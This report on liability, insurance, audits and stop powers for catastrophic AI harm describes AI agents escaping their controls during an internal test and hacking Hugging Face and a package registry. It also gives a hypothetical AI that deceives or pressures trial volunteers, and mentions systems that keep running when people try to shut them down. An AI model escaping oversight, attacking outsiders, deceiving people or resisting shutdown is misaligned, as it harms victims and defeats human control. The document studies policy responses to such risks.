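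A pending case may show how far product liability law can help outsiders. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit images. Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, reports that she sued only the chatbot's maker, not the users who asked for the images. Her claims include strict liability for a defective design, negligence and public nuisance.

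Victims also have to know whom to sue. Dickinson Wright recounts that independent researchers later traced a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to a swarm of OpenAI agents. OpenAI has said it is investigating. CNA reports that AI companies disclosed other escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after outsiders had discovered them. If victims could trace only one disaster in four to its source, a $100 billion disaster would cost the developer an expected $25 billion. In the model, the developer would then leave a 0.4% risk, four times what society wants.

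Contracts can shift the cost again. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause cannot stop an outsider from suing the provider, but it may let the provider recover the damages from its customer. In Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, shifting existing liability between provider and customer changes only the price of access. In practice, a small customer may be unable to pay, and it usually cannot examine or retrain the model.

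### Four proposals

Members of Congress and an advocacy group have proposed ways to fill these gaps.

| Proposal | Standard of fault | Who could sue | Harm it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (September 2025) | Defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty, or strict liability | Individuals, groups of individuals, federal and state attorneys general | Harm from AI systems, treated as products |
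| AI Agent Accountability Act (October 2026) | Recklessly caused damage, for those who knowingly run an agent; lack of reasonable safeguards, for developers | Federal and state attorneys general could seek to block offenders | Hacking |
| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | Would clarify developers' liability for their agents | Third parties who suffer harm | Harm by AI agents |
| Future of Life Institute model bill (July 2026) | Strict liability | Victims, including in class actions, and attorneys general | Catastrophes only |

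Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would settle the argument over whether software counts as a product by declaring AI systems to be products. A victim who alleges a defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible, which is hard if nobody knows how to build a reliably aligned system. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* points out that courts could also infer a defect from circumstantial evidence if the harm is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. The bill would apply to harm that happened before it became law, which could help past victims but cannot change the precautions taken before then.

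The AI Agent Accountability Act, by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, fits the Hugging Face breach most closely. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agents could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, so the bill's provisions for developers and operators would both be relevant. The dispute would then be about what counts as "reasonable", as it is in negligence. The threat of prison also affects executives personally, which no award against the company can do.

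Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is draft legislation to clarify what developers owe when their agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It is meant to make it easier to claim damages (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*), which could matter most for victims who, like Hugging Face, never bought anything from the developer.

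*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The bill covers general-purpose models that are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A harm qualifies if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or destroys at least $1 billion of property, in one event or over twelve months. Victims would not have to prove a defect. Each frontier developer in the chain that produced a model would be liable for the full damages. A developer that releases its model's files would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions. Deployers, universities and end users would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to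 pass the cost on to others.

The high threshold protects ordinary software companies, but it also means that this strict liability applies only to catastrophes. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that developers had disclosed by early November involved damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths. Hugging Face would probably have to rely on existing law, which the bill leaves in place. Developers are also least likely to be able to pay for harms above the threshold.

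The White House has moved towards legal relief, though accounts differ on who would get it. In October 2026 President Trump's new AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 12 November it met to discuss how to get more companies to report attacks. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report incidents in good faith. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, says the relief would go to companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

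An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the measure was meant to get AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that it also protects developers from damages over hacks like the one on Hugging Face. The other accounts do not support this. They describe a recommendation to agencies about enforcement, mostly for the benefit of companies under attack, which does not cancel a victim's right to sue. Developers would have less incentive to prevent attacks by their own AI agents if agencies also spared those that reported such attacks. Haykel calls legal protection in exchange for openness "the carrot". The exchange can be worthwhile if the information prevents more harm than the weaker deterrence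 allows.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software and AI systems as products. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability for a defect is strict. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Only natural persons can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

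### When the damages exceed what the developer owns

Limited liability caps damages just as it caps a tax on actual harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this cap affects the care a company takes. The company considers losses only up to the value of its assets, because others bear the rest.

Shavell found that this problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. The table shows the results of rerunning the model with a $100 billion disaster, a developer that can lose everything it owns, and courts that set reasonable care at $461 million.

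| Developer's assets | Safety spending under strict liability | Remaining risk | Safety spending under negligence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $161 million | 2% | $161 million | 2% |
| $20 billion | $300 million | 0.5% | $300 million | 0.5% |
| $40 billion | $369 million | 0.25% | $461 million | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | $461 million | 0.1% | $461 million | 0.1% |

Under strict liability, a developer takes enough care only if it has the full $100 billion in assets. Under negligence, about $37 billion is enough, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes no damages at all. A developer with $40 billion that takes less than reasonable care pays at least $469 million ($369 million for safety and $100 million in expected damages), so it does better to spend $461 million on reasonable care. For a developer with $20 billion, taking less care costs only $400 million,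 so it prefers to take the risk.

This advantage depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is. If nobody knows which precautions work, a court may set the standard at whatever the industry usually does, and a developer could meet it without making a disaster much less likely. Strict liability avoids that mistake, but as the possible harm grows, it becomes too weak an incentive sooner than negligence does. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the developer should reduce the risk to 0.01%, but a strictly liable developer with only $100 billion would stop at 0.1%.

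A high market valuation encourages care because an AI developer's owners fear losing a valuable company, but the developer could pay less in damages than its valuation suggests. Much of that value consists of expected profits, which could vanish after a disaster, so victims might find little to collect. Developers can also place a risky project in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law lets victims pursue the parent company.

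### Weil's charge on smaller accidents

Because a developer could never pay for a catastrophe, Weil proposes that courts charge it for the risk earlier, when the same kind of failure causes a smaller harm that it can pay for. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation. Economists have long defended punitive damages as a way to correct for cases in which injurers escape liability. If victims win in only one case out of four, damages of four times the harm make the injurer pay, on average, for all the harm it causes. Weil extends this reasoning to harm that has not happened and that nobody could compensate if it did.

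One of his examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer can pay for their treatment. But the case also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable system with the same defect might have done far more damage.

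In the model, suppose that there is one disaster for every 200 smaller accidents of the same kind. Each small accident does $10 million of harm. A disaster would do $95 billion more damage than the developer can pay for. The charge for each small accident is then

$95 billion ÷ 200 = $475 million

on top of the victims' compensation, which the following figures leave out because it is small. A developer that spends $161 million on safety has a 2% chance of disaster and should expect four smaller accidents, so it expects to pay $1.9 billion in punitive damages. If it spends $461 million, it should expect 0.2 accidents and $95 million in punitive damages. Together with its own potential loss of $5 billion, the charge makes it behave as though it would bear the full $100 billion. It never needs $100 billion to pay, because the charge arrives in smaller amounts.

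The result depends on safety spending reducing both kinds of accident in the same proportion. A developer might instead buy a cheap filter that stops 90% of the small accidents but does nothing to prevent disasters. Its expected punitive damages would fall from $1.9 billion to $190 million, while the risk of disaster would stay at 2%. Weil responds that punitive damages should be largest where the best way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. This is sensible, but the court would also have to estimate how much that precaution would have reduced the catastrophic risk.

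The figure of one in 200 is hard to establish because nobody has observed the disaster. The two sides would call experts to speculate about what might have happened, but experts disagree widely, and judges and juries have no special training for this. Rough estimates could still help. If the court set the charge ten times too low, the developer in the example would still reduce the risk from 2% to about 0.7%. If the court set it ten times too high, the developer would spend about $225 million more than it should, or might abandon a useful product. A regulator that taxed expected harm would need a similar estimate, but it could employ specialists and apply one figure to everybody.

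American law presents further obstacles. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement for this kind of risk. The Supreme Court has also read the Constitution's guarantee of due process as a limit on punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be acceptable. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, which would include everyone who might have died in a hypothetical disaster.

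If compensation is $10 million, a limit of nine times that amount would allow $90 million per accident instead of $475 million. In the model, that still cuts the risk to 0.43%, about a fifth of what it was. If courts refused to charge for hypothetical victims at all, only a legislature could impose the charge, for example through a statutory penalty.

Large awards also give developers a strong reason to hide small accidents, since a $10 million accident could lead to a $475 million charge. Some developers have been slow to disclose their agents' escapes even without such a charge. Weil's proposal would therefore need a duty to report accidents, with penalties for concealment that exceed the charge.

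The breach at Hugging Face is the kind of case Weil has in mind, because OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and attacked an outsider but did limited damage. A court that followed his proposal would estimate how often such an escape might end in catastrophe and set the damages OpenAI owes accordingly.

### Compulsory insurance

A government can also require developers to buy insurance for harm to outsiders, as most countries require of drivers. The insurer then pays victims the damages that the developer can't afford. If premiums rise with risk, developers also pay more for creating greater risk, even before any accident.

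Suppose an insurer covers the full $100 billion for a premium equal to the expected payout, with nothing added for its own costs. If the developer spends $161 million on safety, the risk is 2% and the premium is $2 billion. If it spends $461 million, the risk is 0.1% and the premium is $100 million. The extra $300 million of safety spending would save the developer $1.9 billion in premiums, so it would choose the level that is best for society. The developer's optimism about the risk matters under liability alone, but it would not matter here because the premium is based on the insurer's estimate.

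Insurance has the opposite effect if the insurer cannot tell how careful its customer is. With full cover at a fixed price, the developer in the model would spend nothing on safety, and the risk would return to 10%. Insurers limit this problem, known as moral hazard, by making customers pay part of each loss, by inspecting them and by refusing cover to those who ignore their conditions. All of this depends on the insurer being able to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one.

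Insurers have so far mostly tried to limit their exposure to AI. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities linked to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could adopt from January 2026. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, or 0.3% of the damage from the disaster in the model, although one of the newspaper's sources said the cover was much smaller.

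Insurers usually set premiums from records of past losses. Car insurers have data on millions of accidents, but no such record exists for misaligned AI, and each new model may behave differently from the last. Unlike house fires in different cities, AI losses may also hit many customers at once, since a flaw in one widely used model could bring thousands of claims in a week. The industry's resources are also limited. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, estimated the world's insured losses from natural catastrophes in 2024 at $137 billion, not much more than the loss from the single disaster in the economic model.

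Insurers could get some of the missing data if relief from regulators persuaded more companies to disclose attacks. They would learn how often agents escape and what the damage costs, but they would still learn little about a catastrophe that has never happened.

### The nuclear precedent

Private insurers faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. They had almost no loss data and could not cover the worst case, and companies would not build reactors without protection from ruinous claims. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now spreads the cost of an accident over several layers:

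- Each operator buys private insurance, currently about $500 million for a large plant.
- If the damage is greater, the operators of all large reactors contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this raises some $15 billion.
- Liability ends there. Congress has promised to consider whatever further action is needed to compensate the public, but has set no sum aside.

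In a severe accident, operators also give up many of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The insurers inspect the plants. Each operator may have to pay for an accident at another's plant, so it has a reason to care about its competitors' safety. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up an institute to inspect plants and compare their performance.

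In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes that frontier AI developers bear strict but limited liability for catastrophes and near misses, and that they be required to insure against it. He expects insurers to model how disasters could happen, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter rules, as they did in the nuclear industry. He does not regard insurance as a substitute for regulation.

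In the five-developer example, suppose each firm has $5 billion, buys $1 billion of insurance and agrees to pay up to $4 billion after a disaster caused by any of the five. The victims could then collect $21 billion, compared with the $5 billion one developer could pay alone. The firm that caused the disaster would lose no more than before, so its incentive would hardly change. But the other four would lose $16 billion between them, which would give them a reason to monitor that firm. If the group could control each member's safety as a single company would, it would reduce the risk to about 0.5%.

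The comparison with nuclear power has limits. A regulator licenses every American reactor, most reactors share a few basic designs, and the physics of an accident is well understood. Dozens of plants can share a loss, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and they may all have adopted the same flawed method. Critics also call the cap on liability a subsidy, since operators do not pay for the risk above it. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, including decommissioning. That was then nearly $190 billion, more than ten times what Price-Anderson could raise.

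Haykel discusses a broader alternative called "the net", in which a fund compensates victims without having to establish fault. This is quicker for victims than a lawsuit. It does little for safety unless developers pay into the fund according to the risk they create, and that risk is hard to measure, as it is for insurers.

### Waiting for harm or restricting in advance

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) explains when liability works better than regulation. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than the government does, because it lets them choose their own precautions. It also costs less to administer, since courts act only after something has gone wrong. Regulation works better when companies cannot pay for the harm they cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Frontier developers probably know more about their own systems than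 any government does, but they could not pay for the largest harms. This favours liability for ordinary accidents and regulation for catastrophes, with some overlap.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue that society should adopt a technology slowly while it is still learning how dangerous the technology is. In *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans shows that this conclusion depends on how regulators learn about harm. Delay makes sense if the knowledge comes with time or from research. But if regulators learn mainly by watching people use AI, faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner. His case for speed is stronger when people can stop using a system that turns out to be harmful.

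On this reasoning, a clear benefit of liability over restrictions imposed in advance is that people can use the system while the developer pays for problems as they appear. A ban prevents the harm, but it also prevents people from gathering evidence that might have justified lifting the ban. The July breach, for example, showed companies and governments what the agents would do outside a controlled test.

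The argument weakens as harm becomes harder to reverse. Society can learn from a break-in and improve its defences, but it may not get a second chance after an engineered epidemic or the loss of control over a very capable system. Liability requires a functioning court, a defendant with assets, and a victim or heir who can claim them. If a catastrophe destroyed any of these, no damages could be collected. The developer's owners would fear for their own lives, but liability would give them no further reason for caution, even if the damages were doubled. The law can influence their decision only through measures that take effect before the catastrophe, such as an insurance premium, Weil's charge on an earlier accident, or a rule that stops the release.

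## Safety rules, audits and the power to stop a model

A safety rule requires a developer to take a minimum level of precaution or follow a set procedure, and penalizes it for failing to do so. A tax or a damages award lets the developer choose its precautions and pay for the remaining risk. Under a rule the regulator chooses, so it needs to know which precautions are worth their cost.

A developer that cares only about money will compare the cost of obeying with the expected fine, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the model of the developer's choice, suppose that a rule requires the $461 million of safety spending that society wants, and that the developer has $5 billion to lose. If it obeys, it spends $461 million and expects to lose another $5 million in a disaster. If it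 spends its preferred $161 million instead, it expects to lose $100 million. Breaking the rule therefore saves it

$466 million − $261 million = $205 million

and the expected fine has to exceed that. A regulator that catches every violation needs a fine of just over $205 million. One that catches half of them needs $410 million, and one that catches a tenth needs about $2 billion.

The developer's optimism matters less under a safety rule than under a tax on actual harm. Even a developer that thinks a disaster is impossible will obey the rule if the expected fine exceeds $461 million, the full cost of the precautions.

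### From disclosure to a stop order

Disclosure is the lightest duty. The developer must publish its test results and describe its safety methods, often in a document called a system card, but it does not have to reach any particular level of safety. The effect depends on how others use the information. Customers may prefer a safer model, and a court may later use the document as evidence of what the developer knew.

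A required safety plan also commits the developer to test for particular dangers and to respond in a set way if a test goes badly. If the law penalises departures from the plan, the developer has a reason to keep its word. OpenAI had no such reason when it promised computing power to its superalignment team. Penalties also give the developer a reason to promise less, because a vague plan is easier to follow.

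Through incident reporting, the regulator learns about failures after they happen. Like Weil's charge on smaller accidents, it works only if the developer loses more by hiding an incident than by reporting it.

An independent audit can check whether the developer followed its plan or whether the model is dangerous. Following a plan is much easier to verify, but a developer with a weak plan could pass such an audit every year. Checking for danger requires better tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework because its audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist.

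Finally, a regulator may be able to delay a model's release or order the developer to withdraw it. Advance approval, such as the two-stage rule for testing and release, requires the developer to show that the model is acceptable, while an emergency power leaves the model on the market until the government shows that it is dangerous. When the evidence is poor, whichever side has to prove its case will usually lose, so the choice of who must do so can matter more than the exact standard.

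### Which company should bear the duty

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard can make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong company. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and a specialist adapts it, for example for medical screening. The developer raises safety from zero, and the specialist can raise it further. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and the companies agree how to split the revenue before either invests.

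Suppose they share it equally. Without regulation, the game runs as follows:

1. The specialist, which moves last, gets half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds. It adds 0.25, however much the developer has supplied, because beyond that point more safety costs it more than it earns.
2. The developer faces the same costs and also adds 0.25.
3. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 and spends 0.0625, which leaves a profit of 0.1875.

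The regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the rule changes what happens if the developer invests nothing. Before, the specialist would have added its usual 0.25 and stopped. Now it has to reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. It stays, because its revenue of 0.245 just covers its cost of 0.2401. The developer also receives 0.245 without investing, which is more than its earlier profit of 0.1875. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

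A lower standard can reduce safety further. At 0.38, the developer still earns slightly more by supplying nothing (0.19), so safety falls to 0.38. The developer goes back to its old behaviour only if the standard is below 0.375. In the worked example by Laufer and colleagues, the companies renegotiate their shares after the regulator announces the standard of 0.49, and safety falls by the same amount. Laufer and colleagues also prove that some weak standard on the specialist backfires however the companies split the revenue, unless one company takes it all.

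Safety requirements on both companies can benefit both. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1.0, each company adds 0.5 and earns a profit of 0.25. Safety doubles and both companies make more money. A promise would not have achieved this, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would have earned more by adding only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device for this reason. A company that asks for regulation may want a guarantee that its partners will do their share.

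Tsoy models one provider selling to several competing firms and does not find this backfiring effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to the other model's quadratic costs and lack of direct competition and bargaining among firms. In Tsoy's model, each firm aims for a fixed total level of safety and supplies whatever the provider does not. A minimum below that level changes nothing, because the firms would have reached it anyway. The provider also negotiates its fee after it has invested, so it cannot cut its safety work and still collect the same amount.

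A developer that sets its prices after training an AI model is closer to Tsoy's provider, while one that signs a revenue-sharing deal before development is closer to the case in which regulation backfires. Both economic models measure safety by what it is worth to the companies, so neither shows how much a rule would protect outsiders. They do suggest that a regulator should be wary of putting a weak duty only on the companies that use an AI model. The main American state laws put their duties on the developers.

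### Paying auditors to look hard

A rule's effectiveness also depends on who checks for violations. In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments set safety targets, license private regulators and require every AI company to hire one. Competition is supposed to lead these regulators to develop better and cheaper inspection methods. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han examine how a government would have to pay the regulators.

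In the model, a vigilant regulator spends 1 unit more per company than a lax one. It catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while the lax one never does. The government cannot tell in advance which kind a regulator is, but the companies can. In the cases that matter most, companies work safely under a vigilant regulator and cut corners under a lax one, because doing so helps them win the race to market.

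The table shows what each regulator earns per company if the government offers 1.2 units.

| Type of payment | Vigilant regulator, safe companies | Lax regulator, unsafe companies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| Same payment to every regulator | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment withdrawn if the regulator misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

The government pays the bounty only for results, which seems efficient, but a vigilant regulator whose presence makes companies behave well catches nobody and loses money. Regulators then stop investing in oversight, and companies go back to cutting corners. Bova and colleagues compare this danger to the credit rating agencies' failure to notice new risks before the 2007–8 financial crisis.

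The last arrangement, called a vigilant incentive, pays regulators for deterrence even when there are no unsafe companies to catch. It works if the payment exceeds the extra cost of vigilance, which is 1 unit in the model. In simulations where regulators and companies copy their more successful peers, many regulators become vigilant under this scheme, but some relax once every company is behaving well, and unsafe work then returns.

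A larger payment increases vigilance but can also lead regulators to slow work whose benefits exceed its risks. In the model, a government agency with the same detection rate deters more unsafe work but also holds back more useful work, because it keeps inspecting where inspection does no good. This drawback matters less as the harm to outsiders grows.

Under this scheme, the government can withdraw a payment only if it discovers what the private regulator missed, so it needs capable inspectors of its own. If the missed problem is a catastrophe, the government will discover it too late to prevent it.

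Real audit markets may start from a worse position than the model. Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer also risks losing a customer each time it reports a serious fault. Even an independent investigator may need the developer's help. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The AI model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

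### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

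California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident, though Illinois doesn't require a safety framework until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models across the country. Illinois will also require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from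 models they use internally, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). This matters because a model can escape or do damage before the company sells access to it.

Illinois's SB 315 also goes beyond disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the law's requirement for independent verification with other laws' reliance on developers' own reports. From 2028, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's framework requirements. The audit will therefore mainly test whether a developer did what it said it would do.

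California will certify independent verification organisations by January 2028 under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that on the same day he signed AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Certification could help keep out auditors who lack competence or independence, but the vigilant incentive also requires someone to check afterwards what the auditors missed.

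Ordinary victims cannot use these laws to collect damages. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts. California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general, though employees can sue over retaliation.

The fines are small for the companies they cover. The table compares them with the $500 million revenue threshold and with $20 billion, a realistic revenue for an industry leader.

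| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 1 ÷ 500 = 0.2% | 1 ÷ 20,000 = 0.005% |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 1 ÷ 500 = 0.2% | 1 ÷ 20,000 = 0.005% |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6% | 3 ÷ 20,000 = 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 3% ($15 million) | 3% ($600 million) |

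Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois figures. The developer that earns $20 billion a year takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. If breaking a rule saved it $205 million, as in the earlier example, 69 fines of $3 million would be needed to remove the gain. The EU's maximum fine of $600 million would be enough if the Commission detected slightly more than one violation in three and imposed the maximum each time.

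The comparison is unfair to the states, because most of what their laws require costs little. A developer would save little by refusing to publish a document, and a fine would bring bad publicity and help anyone suing the company on other grounds. Small fines are probably enough to get developers to file reports, but they are too small to make a developer spend hundreds of millions of dollars on safety or delay a profitable model.

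CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the strictest state bills failed while more moderate ones became law. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but an agreement with the governor later cut them by 90%.

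Congress has passed no comparable law, but the federal government has still taken a model off the market. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to its Mythos model (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The administration lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, around the end of that month. Export law lets officials act quickly, but it sets no safety standard for developers because Congress wrote it to keep technology away from foreign adversaries.

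### Proposals in Congress

Several bills would give the government a power designed specifically to stop models. They differ in who decides and how much danger is required.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents, outside structured testing |
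| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term threat to kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or to cause damage above $1 billion |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the ban itself | A system that meets the bill's definition of superintelligence |

The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, has the widest reach of the bills that allow development to continue. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. The emergency power would cover a developer's training and internal use of a model as well as its release, so the Secretary could act before a dangerous model reached the public.

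Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a system when it is new and least understood, unless the department treated it as a version of an older one.

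The bill also covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems offered to other parties. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, but that breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The testing exclusion has a sensible purpose, because having to report everything they provoke could discourage testers from looking for problems. Congress could protect testing and still cover such a breach by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

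Fines under the Kill Switch Act would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. After 30 days at the higher rate, they would total $600 million, which is the EU's maximum for the developer in the table. But that developer earns about $55 million a day. If an order stopped all its sales, paying the fine could cost it less than obeying, unless a court added further sanctions.

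Anthropic's draft bill would apply to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The budget test would cover a well-funded developer with few customers. Baker Botts reports that outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about an imminent danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

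These thresholds apply to the harm a model threatens to cause, so the government would not have to wait for people to die. But it would have to persuade a judge that the risk was foreseeable and near, and no other agency could suspend the model. Court approval protects a company from arbitrary officials, but it takes time, and the developer would probably know far more about the model than the judge.

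A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Such a ban does not depend on fines or on estimates of the probability of disaster, but it does need a workable definition. The ban could cover existing systems if any one of these abilities were enough. If all of them were required, a developer might argue that its model lacked one, and a regulator would need reliable tests to prove otherwise.

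Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on another approach in September. According to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, the bill would require companies to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes and let the federal government block unsafe releases, a decision companies could challenge in court. The negotiators had not published the bill's text, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

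In September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies largely on measures such as internal and external auditors and leaves open the possibility of later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The accord may spread good practice among companies that already want it. A company that breaks its commitments would be embarrassed but not fined, so the accord adds little to the incentives that failed to make OpenAI keep its superalignment pledge.

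### What could pass after the midterms

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 at least in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll gave AI and data centres considerable weight in their choice.

These majorities are large enough to pass a bill in the House and hold hearings, but not to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus. Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override a Trump veto. AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

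The dispute over state law is a further obstacle. Congress can make federal rules a floor, which lets states set stricter ones, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Developers generally favour a ceiling because they would have one set of rules to follow. Supporters of strict rules consider a ceiling dangerous because states could not make up for a weak or poorly enforced federal law.

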